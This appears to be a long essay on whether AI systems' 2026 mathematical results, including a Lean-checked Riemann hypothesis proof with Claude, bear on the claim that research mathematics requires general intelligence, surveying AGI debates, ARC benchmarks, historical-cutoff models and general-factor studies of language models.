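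Both proofs end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. The models took a more direct approach instead of using Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed for this question.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln(x), we would expect about 78,627. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000.

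Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Verifying the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written proof checkers accepted it. Understanding the proof will take much longer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one expert who said that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person",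 and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

### How much did people do?

The amount of human direction varied widely. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of related results. Most of these took an average of about three hours of computing on the ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

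In November three computer scientists published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. The method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the map. Researchers had wanted to know for decades whether such a method existed. The three wrote that the main ideas came entirely from Astra 6.2, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the proof and simplified it.

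The Riemann proof was a collaboration between Claude and Levent Alpöge. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis on request earlier in the year and failed, but had found a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function along the way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which gives both partners a large share of the credit. Alpöge had Claude work with him to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, then chose the real problem that most resembled it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and came up with dozens of the surprising steps near the end.

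| Result | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Translated the problems into Lean |
| Most of OpenAI's October 2026 results | Internal frontier model | Chose each problem and wrote one prompt |
| Spanning trees, November 2026 | Astra 6.2 | Checked and simplified the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude | Guided it for months |

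The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone. If he is right, the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis includes Alpöge as well as Claude, so the result can't refute the strong hypothesis.

Marcus also argues that AGI has not arrived, because if it had, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. His argument wrongly assumes that any general intelligence could prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided, when every human mathematician who tried in the previous 160 years had failed.

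The October results are much better evidence about what a model can do alone. In effect, OpenAI fixed the human contribution in advance and gave the model about 4,000 new problems. Nobody had to find a special intermediate goal for each one, as Winker did for EQP. The model made no progress on most of the problems, but that hardly matters, since human mathematicians had also failed to solve all of them.

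### Are these models general?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence, using a common definition of it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that no test gives a sharp boundary. But they argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that we already credit individual humans with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than these models provide. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and includes replies from philosophers.

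The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the same behaviour can justify different conclusions. In a grocery shop you can recognise an apple at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if you knew that many people had worked hard to make things that merely look like apples. Maudlin thinks that what we know about how engineers built a language model should similarly affect what we infer from its answers. He also gave the example of a giant lookup table. The budget in the strong hypothesis excludes such a table, but his argument about apples doesn't depend on it.

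Another critic, Will Conner, suggested that a general intelligence must carry knowledge from one domain to another and form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues had answered a similar objection by arguing that intelligence does not require autonomy, since an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. That reply is good enough for a hypothesis about proving theorems on request, but it is less useful for open-ended research, where choosing the problem is part of the task.

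The objection about learning is more serious, because general intelligence, as defined here, is partly an ability to learn. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but how someone learned chess helps us judge whether they could also learn bridge. A player who had simply memorised millions of chess positions would be unlikely to learn bridge.

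Yudkowsky and Soares had a similar worry in mid-2025. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another of their book's online resources, they guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. It could recite from far more textbooks than a child could, but perhaps only because it had memorised many shallow patterns, whereas the child uses fewer and deeper ones. They added that the answer to the title's question depends on what one means by it.

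Scoring abilities separately shows how uneven a model's competence can be. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed awarding up to ten points for each of ten cognitive abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since then.

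People also disagree about how much such a gap matters. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared the weaknesses of language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to form new memories. Duffy did not think these conditions deprive people of general intelligence. But someone with severe Korsakoff's syndrome would have great trouble learning a new profession, which is much of what the definition requires.

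Using these models to test the strong hypothesis also requires judging how general they are without counting mathematics, or the hypothesis becomes true by definition. Models that write software, translate and discuss medicine are still far broader than AlphaProof. It is much harder to tell whether they can learn something unlike anything in their training, because their training covers so much.

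### Two claims that cannot both be true

Ruthenis's 2023 essay made a prediction that the new theorems contradict. It combined two claims:

1. Language models are not generally intelligent, and making them larger will not change that.
2. A system without general intelligence will not contribute novel results.

Together, the claims imply that larger language models will not contribute novel results. If the models of 2026 are larger versions of those of 2023, at least one of the claims is false, but we can't tell from the theorems which one.

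Someone can keep the claim about novelty and conclude that language models have become general. The strong hypothesis then survives, because a general system did the important task. The alternative is to give up the claim about novelty and still deny that language models are general. In that case, a system without general intelligence has proved major open conjectures, which is the top right cell of the table of outcomes, and the hypothesis is false for any list of important tasks that includes such proofs.

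Ruthenis could dismiss EQP's proof as the work of a tool rather than a research assistant, but that objection doesn't apply to a model that reads an open problem in ordinary mathematical English and returns a paper.

One can also keep both claims by denying that the models of 2026 are just larger than those of 2023. Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that nobody was really training models to pursue goals, and that learning how to do so might take a breakthrough as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Perhaps reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was that breakthrough, in which case models gained general intelligence between 2023 and 2026.

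This is consistent, but it fits poorly with the rest of Ruthenis's essay. Ruthenis expected a sharp jump in ability when a system becomes general, and feared that the first such system would be strongly superintelligent almost at once. From the outside, progress looks fast but gradual: a near-gold score at the Olympiad in 2024, a gold score in 2025, one important counterexample in May 2026 and hundreds of results by October. Ruthenis did allow that a weak general intelligence might appear first and go unnoticed, so the gradual record doesn't rule out a threshold, but it makes it hard to say when any system crossed it.

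### Is a new theorem novel enough?

A defender might also question whether these results are novel in Ruthenis's sense. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* points out that if you tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it will answer 2, although it has surely never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis argues that training has given the model a template for sums with an unknown, and the model only has to fill in the blanks. That template falls under a more abstract one for solving equations, which in turn falls under one for mathematical reasoning in general. On this view, a model with enough templates can handle almost any question, but it never makes a new template by itself.

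On this account, the proofs of 2026 are enormous feats of filling in blanks. Some evidence supports this. Alpöge says the Riemann proof descends from an older argument by Stepanov, and a number theorist told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Fields medalist Tim Gowers has pointed out that the model that solved Erdős's problem relied on difficult mathematics by humans, though he thinks no human deserves credit for the solution.

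But human mathematicians also build on their predecessors, and some of the new results are hard to describe as filling in blanks. Moshkovitz knew the existing codes well and did not recognise this one. Some answers also contradicted what most experts believed, so a model that only repeated the consensus would not have found them. For example, the ordinary way to multiply two n×n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and since the late 1960s researchers have looked for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. Many were sure it was 2. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better.

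In 2023 Ruthenis reported a vague sense that language models' ideas were all "stale" and less creative than an average person's. That was a fair description of the models then available and part of the case that they lacked general intelligence, but it no longer fits current models.

Ruthenis also sets a harder standard in the essay and would accept the invention of a new field of science on the spot as definitive proof of general intelligence. None of the 2026 results clearly meets that standard. Most answer questions that people had asked decades earlier. The strange code might one day start a new field, but hardly anybody understands it yet.

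This standard is far too demanding to support the claim that language models are not general. Ruthenis says that only a strongly superintelligent system could meet it. Nearly every human would fail it, so a model's failure is almost no evidence about whether the model is general. The standard is more useful for defending the strong hypothesis, but only because it shortens the list, which means accepting that a specialised system might prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

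If filling in blanks was enough to prove these theorems, the claim about novelty is still false, because a system that cannot make new templates proved them. The defence is consistent with Ruthenis's view of language models, but it contradicts the view that research needs more than filling in blanks.

Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is also relevant to the harder standard. While working on something else, the model found a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function that nobody had asked for, and offered to write it up. This is a small step towards the open-ended work that remains on the shortened list, although a person had chosen the general direction.

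### Why the theorems neither refute the hypothesis nor prove it

Even if Chen and colleagues are right that the models are general, the theorems can't be used to test the strong hypothesis. They are consistent with it, but a specialised system might also have proved VP ≠ VNP.

AlphaProof makes that possibility hard to dismiss. It and its companion program came within a point of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a year before a general-purpose model reached gold. DeepMind and its rivals then put most of their effort into general models. If they had spent as much on successors to AlphaProof, those systems might have stalled at contest problems or got as far as the Unique Games Conjecture. Defenders of the hypothesis have to claim that they would have stalled, but the record since 2024 can't show whether that is true.

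If the models are not general, the October results refute the strong hypothesis for any list that includes proving major conjectures from a short prompt. This is a problem for anyone who thinks both that language models lack general intelligence and that real mathematics requires it. Marcus can argue that a human supplied the general intelligence in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. But for a result that came from one prompt, the human only picked a well-known problem and typed it in, and it would be odd to say that this was the part that required general intelligence.

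How we interpret the theorems therefore depends on whether the models are general, and more theorems won't settle that question. Removing abilities from a model would be a more informative test. If researchers could remove every ability except mathematics, including the ability to learn anything else, and the model still proved theorems of this standard, it would be a counterexample to the strong general intelligence hypothesis. If the model could no longer do mathematics either, that would be some evidence that the abilities depend on each other, provided that the removal process hadn't damaged its mathematical ability directly.

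### What the results do for the efficiency claim

The theorems are much better evidence that a general system is the cheapest way to do mathematics. Willison (2026) notes that each of the ten August results cost OpenAI less than $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release gives a rough idea of the success rate, with one group of results for about every 11 problems tried. If the August model had succeeded equally often and its failures had cost as much as its successes, each result would have cost about $21,500, which is still less than half a year's salary for most mathematicians.

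These figures exclude the cost of building the model, which is far greater. But the developers spread that cost across everyone who uses the model to write software or draft letters, whereas the whole cost of a specialised prover would have to be justified by its mathematics alone. This gives general models an economic advantage that would exist even if a specialised prover needed less computing power to build and run.

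OpenAI's decision to use a general model for mathematics doesn't show that it compared the alternatives and found specialised provers worse, because it wanted a general model to sell anyway.

It is also unclear whether the advantage extends to other important work. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. Mathematics has the best test of all, because a computer can check a proof in Lean and give the model immediate feedback. A specialised prover can learn from the same feedback. If this checking explains most of the progress, mathematics may be one of the tasks where generality matters least, and the savings from using a general model may come mainly from sharing its cost with its other users.

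## Can unfamiliar problems separate general from specialised competence?

The theorems that AI models proved in 2026 can't be used to test the strong hypothesis until someone establishes whether those models are general. One way to find out is to give a system a task that its design and training didn't prepare it for and measure how well it learns. Unlike a Turing test, this doesn't require the system to pass for a person. If the task is also unrelated to mathematics, the tester can judge generality without using the theorems as evidence.

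### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, while a professional who played five games a day for forty years would play 73,000. We can infer that a person who plays Go well also learns well, since nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer this about a program that had 67 times as much practice.

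Chollet concluded that skill at a task never proves intelligence, unless the task is to learn many different new tasks. This conclusion assumes unlimited knowledge or data, so it doesn't contradict the strong hypothesis, which assumes limited resources. Defenders of the hypothesis can agree that developers can produce skill with enough knowledge or data, but answer that some tasks, such as research mathematics, would require too much of either unless developers build a general system.

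Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, using four terms:

- Task scope is the range of tasks over which someone measures the system. A program might learn board games quickly and languages not at all.
- Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts on a task, including anything useful that its programmers wrote in.
- Experience is the information about the task that it receives while learning.
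- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. If the two are identical, it is zero.

Roughly, each task then adds this much to a system's score:

> skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over the tasks in scope and over the courses of training that reach the required skill, and gives more weight to tasks the tester values more.

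Suppose two programs reach a skill of 1 in a new card game whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). Both started with prior knowledge of 0.2, but the first needed experience of 0.05 and the second needed 0.8. Chollet's measure divides skill times difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, so the game adds 0.5/0.25 = 2 to the first program's score and 0.5/1 = 0.5 to the second's. By this measure, the first program is four times as intelligent on this task, even though both play equally well.

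### A puzzle with three bars

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that people grasp in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that no solver gains much from schooling.

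Here is an invented example. In the first pair, the input has three grey bars side by side, 1, 3 and 2 squares tall. The output is the same except that the middle bar is blue. In the second pair, the bars are 4, 2 and 1 squares tall, and the left one turns blue. The new grid has bars of 2, 3 and 5 squares. Which one should be blue?

The first pair fits both "colour the middle bar" and "colour the tallest bar". The second pair rules out the middle bar, so the answer is the bar of 5. But "colour the first bar from the left that is taller than 2 squares" also fits both pairs, and would pick the bar of 3. Hardly anyone considers that rule, because people prefer simple ones. A machine needs a similar preference, and must apply it to a rule it may never have encountered before. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, since the solver must get every square right and there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill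 a 10×10 grid with ten colours.

### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize, an annual contest, scored 24.03% on it. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen's entry won this year with 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85%. The contest was decided on puzzles hidden from the teams.

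*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and test them on the examples. Another copy then inspects and revises their answers. The model is general-purpose, but Frieder removed parts of it to fit it on the contest's hardware and trained it further for the contest.

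ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids of earlier versions with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules and no goal. The player has to act to find out what the objects are and what counts as winning. The scoring compares the number of actions taken on each level with the number people needed on their first try, so a machine that wins by trying everything scores badly. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

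In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two of the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
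| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the counterexample the paired test was meant to find. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s, but scored 7.78% on games that people can learn without instructions. Someone could have concluded that solving a famous conjecture doesn't require the ability to learn new things.

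That conclusion would have been premature. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Under the official set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, no leading model had got past the first level. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, so the low score was largely due to the set-up rather than a lack of ability.

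Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score further with Schema, software that makes a model write a game's workings as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. But Schema's designers supplied the method of investigation, and a test of general learning should partly measure whether a model can devise one itself. GPT-6 Astra needed less of this help. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of play.

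This is good evidence that the best general-purpose models can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, and it makes their generality harder to deny. But games are only one kind of thing to learn, and a system could be excellent at them and still be unable to learn a language.

### Seven million parameters

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) shows how narrow a successful puzzle solver can be. Its network has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It beat much larger language models, including DeepSeek R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

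The network, called the Tiny Recursive Model, has only two layers, which it applies repeatedly. It keeps a proposed answer and a scratchpad of numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times and then revises the answer. A version trained separately on 1,000 very hard Sudokus solved 87% of new ones, but none of these networks can read text.

The training explains much of the result. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) examines a public copy of the network that scored 40%. Its developers trained it on 1,000 variants of each example pair, made by swapping colours and rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. At test time, the network also answered 1,000 variants of each puzzle, and a majority vote decided the final answer. With a single attempt and no vote, it scored 29.25%.

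The network also received a label for each puzzle, and it learned what the label meant by training on that puzzle's example pairs. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it a blank or wrong label, its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the label works as a key to a stored program for that puzzle. This network has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt an answer, whereas a language model can read the examples and try straight away.

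This is legitimate, because every solver may use the example pairs and the answers stayed hidden. But it makes the comparison with language models uneven, since most of them had no such training on the test puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network from scratch in a similar way and got almost the same score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and still solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

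In Chollet's terms, the developers built in prior knowledge by swapping the colours, namely that the particular colours rarely matter. The variants also gave the network a great deal of practice. Its task scope is tiny, so even very efficient learning within that scope would not make it general.

ARC-AGI-1 was therefore misleading in both directions, since a network that could only solve puzzles outscored models that could also translate, write code and answer questions about history. The harder versions seem to separate narrow systems from general ones better. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, far behind the winner. But such networks could catch up, and a high score on any version shows only that a system can learn puzzles.

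### Removing a field from the training data

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay proposed a test that would control what a model already knows. Researchers would remove everything about one scientific field, such as complexity theory, from the training data. They would then give the model the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it reinvents the field. Ruthenis doubted that outsiders can easily tell whether an AI is general, but agreed that the test was worth pursuing.

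Complexity theory would be difficult to remove from the training data because books on other subjects mention it. A programming manual may advise against looking for an exact method for a problem because it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. A cryptography textbook may explain that a cipher is safe because factoring large numbers takes too long. If researchers delete only the books on complexity theory, the model could still learn much of the field from remarks like these. But if they also delete the manuals and cryptography books, the model may fail because it knows too little about computers.

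A cutoff date for training data is easier to define than the boundary of a field. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis had proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

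Explaining those 43 arcseconds would be impressive, but the model could have adjusted its theory to fit a number in its training data. The bending of starlight that astronomers looked for in the 1919 eclipse is a better check. In 1911 Einstein predicted that light passing close to the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, while general relativity gives about 1.75. Text up to 1911 could not contain the 1.75 figure, so a model trained only on that text would have to derive it.

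Success would be strong evidence that a machine can form new concepts, but it would not show that the machine can learn anything besides physics. We would learn very little from a failure, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

### Models that know only the past

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it relates to the question only indirectly. Researchers have to train a model from scratch on old text instead.

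Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Nearly all of this text comes from printed pages, so software had to turn scanned images into text. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI models for this step because such models sometimes fill in an unclear passage with present-day facts.

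*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 dated historical events to check whether later text leaked into its model's training data. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff probably means that it did. Correct answers about earlier events are harder to interpret, since the model might have learned about them from a modern history book. A modern language model chose the events and scored the answers, which favours events that are still famous.

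Another way to check a cutoff is to measure the probability a model gives to each next word in text about different years. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) did this for a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, using histories that scholars compiled later. The probability fell gradually for later years, starting before 1840. Court chronicles make up most of the later material, and those in the training data stop at 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. The probability also fell in models whose training text did not end in 1840, so the fall alone doesn't show that the cutoff worked.

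The same problem would affect Hassabis's test. Books lag behind discoveries, and most text published by 1911 was older than special relativity, so the ideas that matter most for the test would appear in only a tiny part of the training data.

Leaks are also hard to rule out in so much text. If a collection the size of Talkie's were split into pages of 1,000 tokens, and one page in 100,000 were modern text with the wrong date, the model would train on 2,600 modern pages. One page about Einstein could spoil the test.

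The small amount of old text is a more basic limit. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, almost 60 times as many as Talkie had. The models that proved theorems in 2026 also trained at length on problems whose answers a computer could check, and a historical model would need similar training built using only the mathematics of 1911. Without that training, its failure to find general relativity would be weak evidence about what today's models could do with the same knowledge.

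### Sequences with short explanations

Another way to avoid familiar material is to test models on number sequences. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a sequence continues and find a formula or program that produces it. The test is based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence.

The first 100 square numbers have low complexity because one line of code can print them. A list of 100 numbers picked at random usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the list itself. The digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, so a file-compression program does no better on them than on random digits, but a short program can calculate as many as you like. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil, who led the SuperARC team, describes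 the history of science as this kind of compression, in which a small model replaces a mass of observations about planets and stars.

As the sequences became more complex, the language models' formulas grew longer and less orderly, until some models merely repeated the sequence. When asked for several ways to produce a sequence, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did relatively well, while those from Meta and Mistral did worst. Newer versions often scored below older ones. Zenil takes this as a sign that developers have been tuning their models to human-centred tests. He thinks the models combine things they have seen before and fail when they have no more of these to use.

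The models in that task included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Zenil himself describes some of the mathematical proofs from spring 2026 as very creative, though he attributes them to the combination of language models and symbolic methods.

SuperARC also has trouble separating general systems from specialised ones. It tested three specialised forecasting programs on predicting the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple hidden structure, the best was right 70% of the time and the other two barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. The gold standard was the team's own method, which estimates complexity by running huge numbers of small programs and recording what they print. That method is as specialised as the Tiny Recursive Model, so if it gets the best score, a good score doesn't require general intelligence.

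A bad score doesn't show that a system lacks general competence, either. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on these tasks. They argue only that people could solve them in principle, given unlimited time.

### How far is a new problem from an old one?

Every test in this family assumes that the tester knows which problems are new to a system. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is meant to measure this novelty, but like SuperARC it depends on finding the shortest program that solves a problem. Mathematicians have proved that no method can do this in every case, so researchers have to use estimates. In practice, nobody has worked out which problems are similar to each other.

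How similar two problems look is a poor guide to whether the same method will solve them. Getting dressed so that your socks go on before your shoes looks nothing like installing software packages that depend on one another, but the same method gives a correct order for both. Finding the shortest route between two towns looks a lot like finding the longest route that visits no town twice, but a computer can do the first quickly on a map of a whole country, while nobody knows a fast method for the second.

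A problem that looks new may be a combination of old ones. Vakde says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that the reasoning of leading models still depended on what their training had covered, which lets information about a benchmark leak into a model even if the answers stay secret. A developer can generate millions of puzzles in the same style and train a model on them, which makes the hidden puzzles less new to the model than they look.

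If any blend of existing ideas disqualifies a solution, the objection implies that no human has ever shown general intelligence either. Even general relativity combined an existing geometry with existing ideas about motion and gravity, and Einstein needed a friend, Marcel Grossmann, to point him to the geometry.

Puzzles that combine known concepts are a better test of general competence when the combinations are harder to anticipate. If a model knows 1,000 concepts, a developer could make practice puzzles for all 499,500 pairs, but nobody could prepare it for all of the about 8 trillion sets of five. A tester could set puzzles that combine two concepts, then three, then more, and record where performance drops. If a model does well on pairs but its performance collapses at three, it has probably learned particular combinations. A slow decline would suggest that it can make new ones, although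 some decline is inevitable because the puzzles also get longer.

Other designs reduce the worry in different ways, but each has a price.

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden puzzles | Memorised answers | Practice on similar puzzles | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
| New games with no instructions | Stored solutions to that game | Familiar parts in a new arrangement | People must keep inventing games and trying them out |
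| A missing field or a cutoff date | Knowledge of the answer, if nothing leaks | Learning in other fields | A full training run and often a weaker model |
| Sequences of rising complexity | Reliance on facts about the world | Anything other than sequences | Many people would fail too |

Hiding the puzzles probably matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.78% on the hidden ones, though the hidden games may be harder. Even a test with hidden puzzles can become outdated. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the benchmark as the only general test of its kind that models had not mastered, and by December one model had scored 100%. Faisal reports that the organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

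Leaving a field out of a model's training data would tell us more if researchers then tested whether the model could learn the field, rather than invent it. After training a model without complexity theory, they could give it a single textbook on the subject and measure how quickly it learns to solve the exercises. Many students can do this, so failure would show a real weakness, whereas failure to invent the field would not, since almost no one could do that. A second model trained on the full data, including complexity theory, would show how well the first could have done with the usual training.

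Testing one field would not be enough, because a system that can learn only mathematics might still learn complexity theory easily. Researchers would have to repeat the test with subjects as different as organic chemistry and contract law. Removing each of the three subjects from a different model's training data would take four full training runs, including one for the comparison model.

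## Do abilities in different domains rise and fall together?

Testing one system on unfamiliar problems shows how broad its abilities are, while comparing many systems can show whether excellence in one domain goes with breadth. If every system that is highly competent at research mathematics can also learn law or chemistry, that supports the claim that mathematics needs general intelligence. The claim loses support if engineers can raise one ability while the others stay the same or fall.

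### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. A correlation measures this tendency, and is 1 when the scores on two tests rise in exact proportion and 0 when they have no such relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the typical correlation between two mental tests as 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, two-thirds of the people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other.

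Because scores on the tests are all correlated, a single number can summarise much of each person's results. This number estimates the general factor, which usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores. If twelve tests were uncorrelated, a single number could account for at most about 8% of the variation.

The general factor describes differences between people, so it is not general intelligence in the strong hypothesis's sense. Someone with a low score can still learn to cook, drive and speak a second language.

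### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. They took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Their 12 tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, history, health, law and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for humans.

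The test that correlated most strongly with the general factor combined algebra, statistics and econometrics. Models that were good at mathematics therefore usually did well on the other tests too, as a defender of the strong hypothesis would hope.

Ilić and Gignac caution that their tests were all verbal, so they were more alike than the tests psychologists give to people. They also note that many were very long, which reduces random error and so raises the measured correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. They called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or just acquired knowledge.

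The choice of models is a bigger problem. Every model in the sample could read and answer questions in English, so the sample left out systems that excel in one domain and are incompetent everywhere else, such as EQP, AlphaFold and the Tiny Recursive Model. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but these were all language models too.

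### One factor or several?

Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three in a sample of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns adjusted for model size and for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first involves simple counting and formulas, the second common sense and sarcasm, and the third keeping track of several things over many steps.

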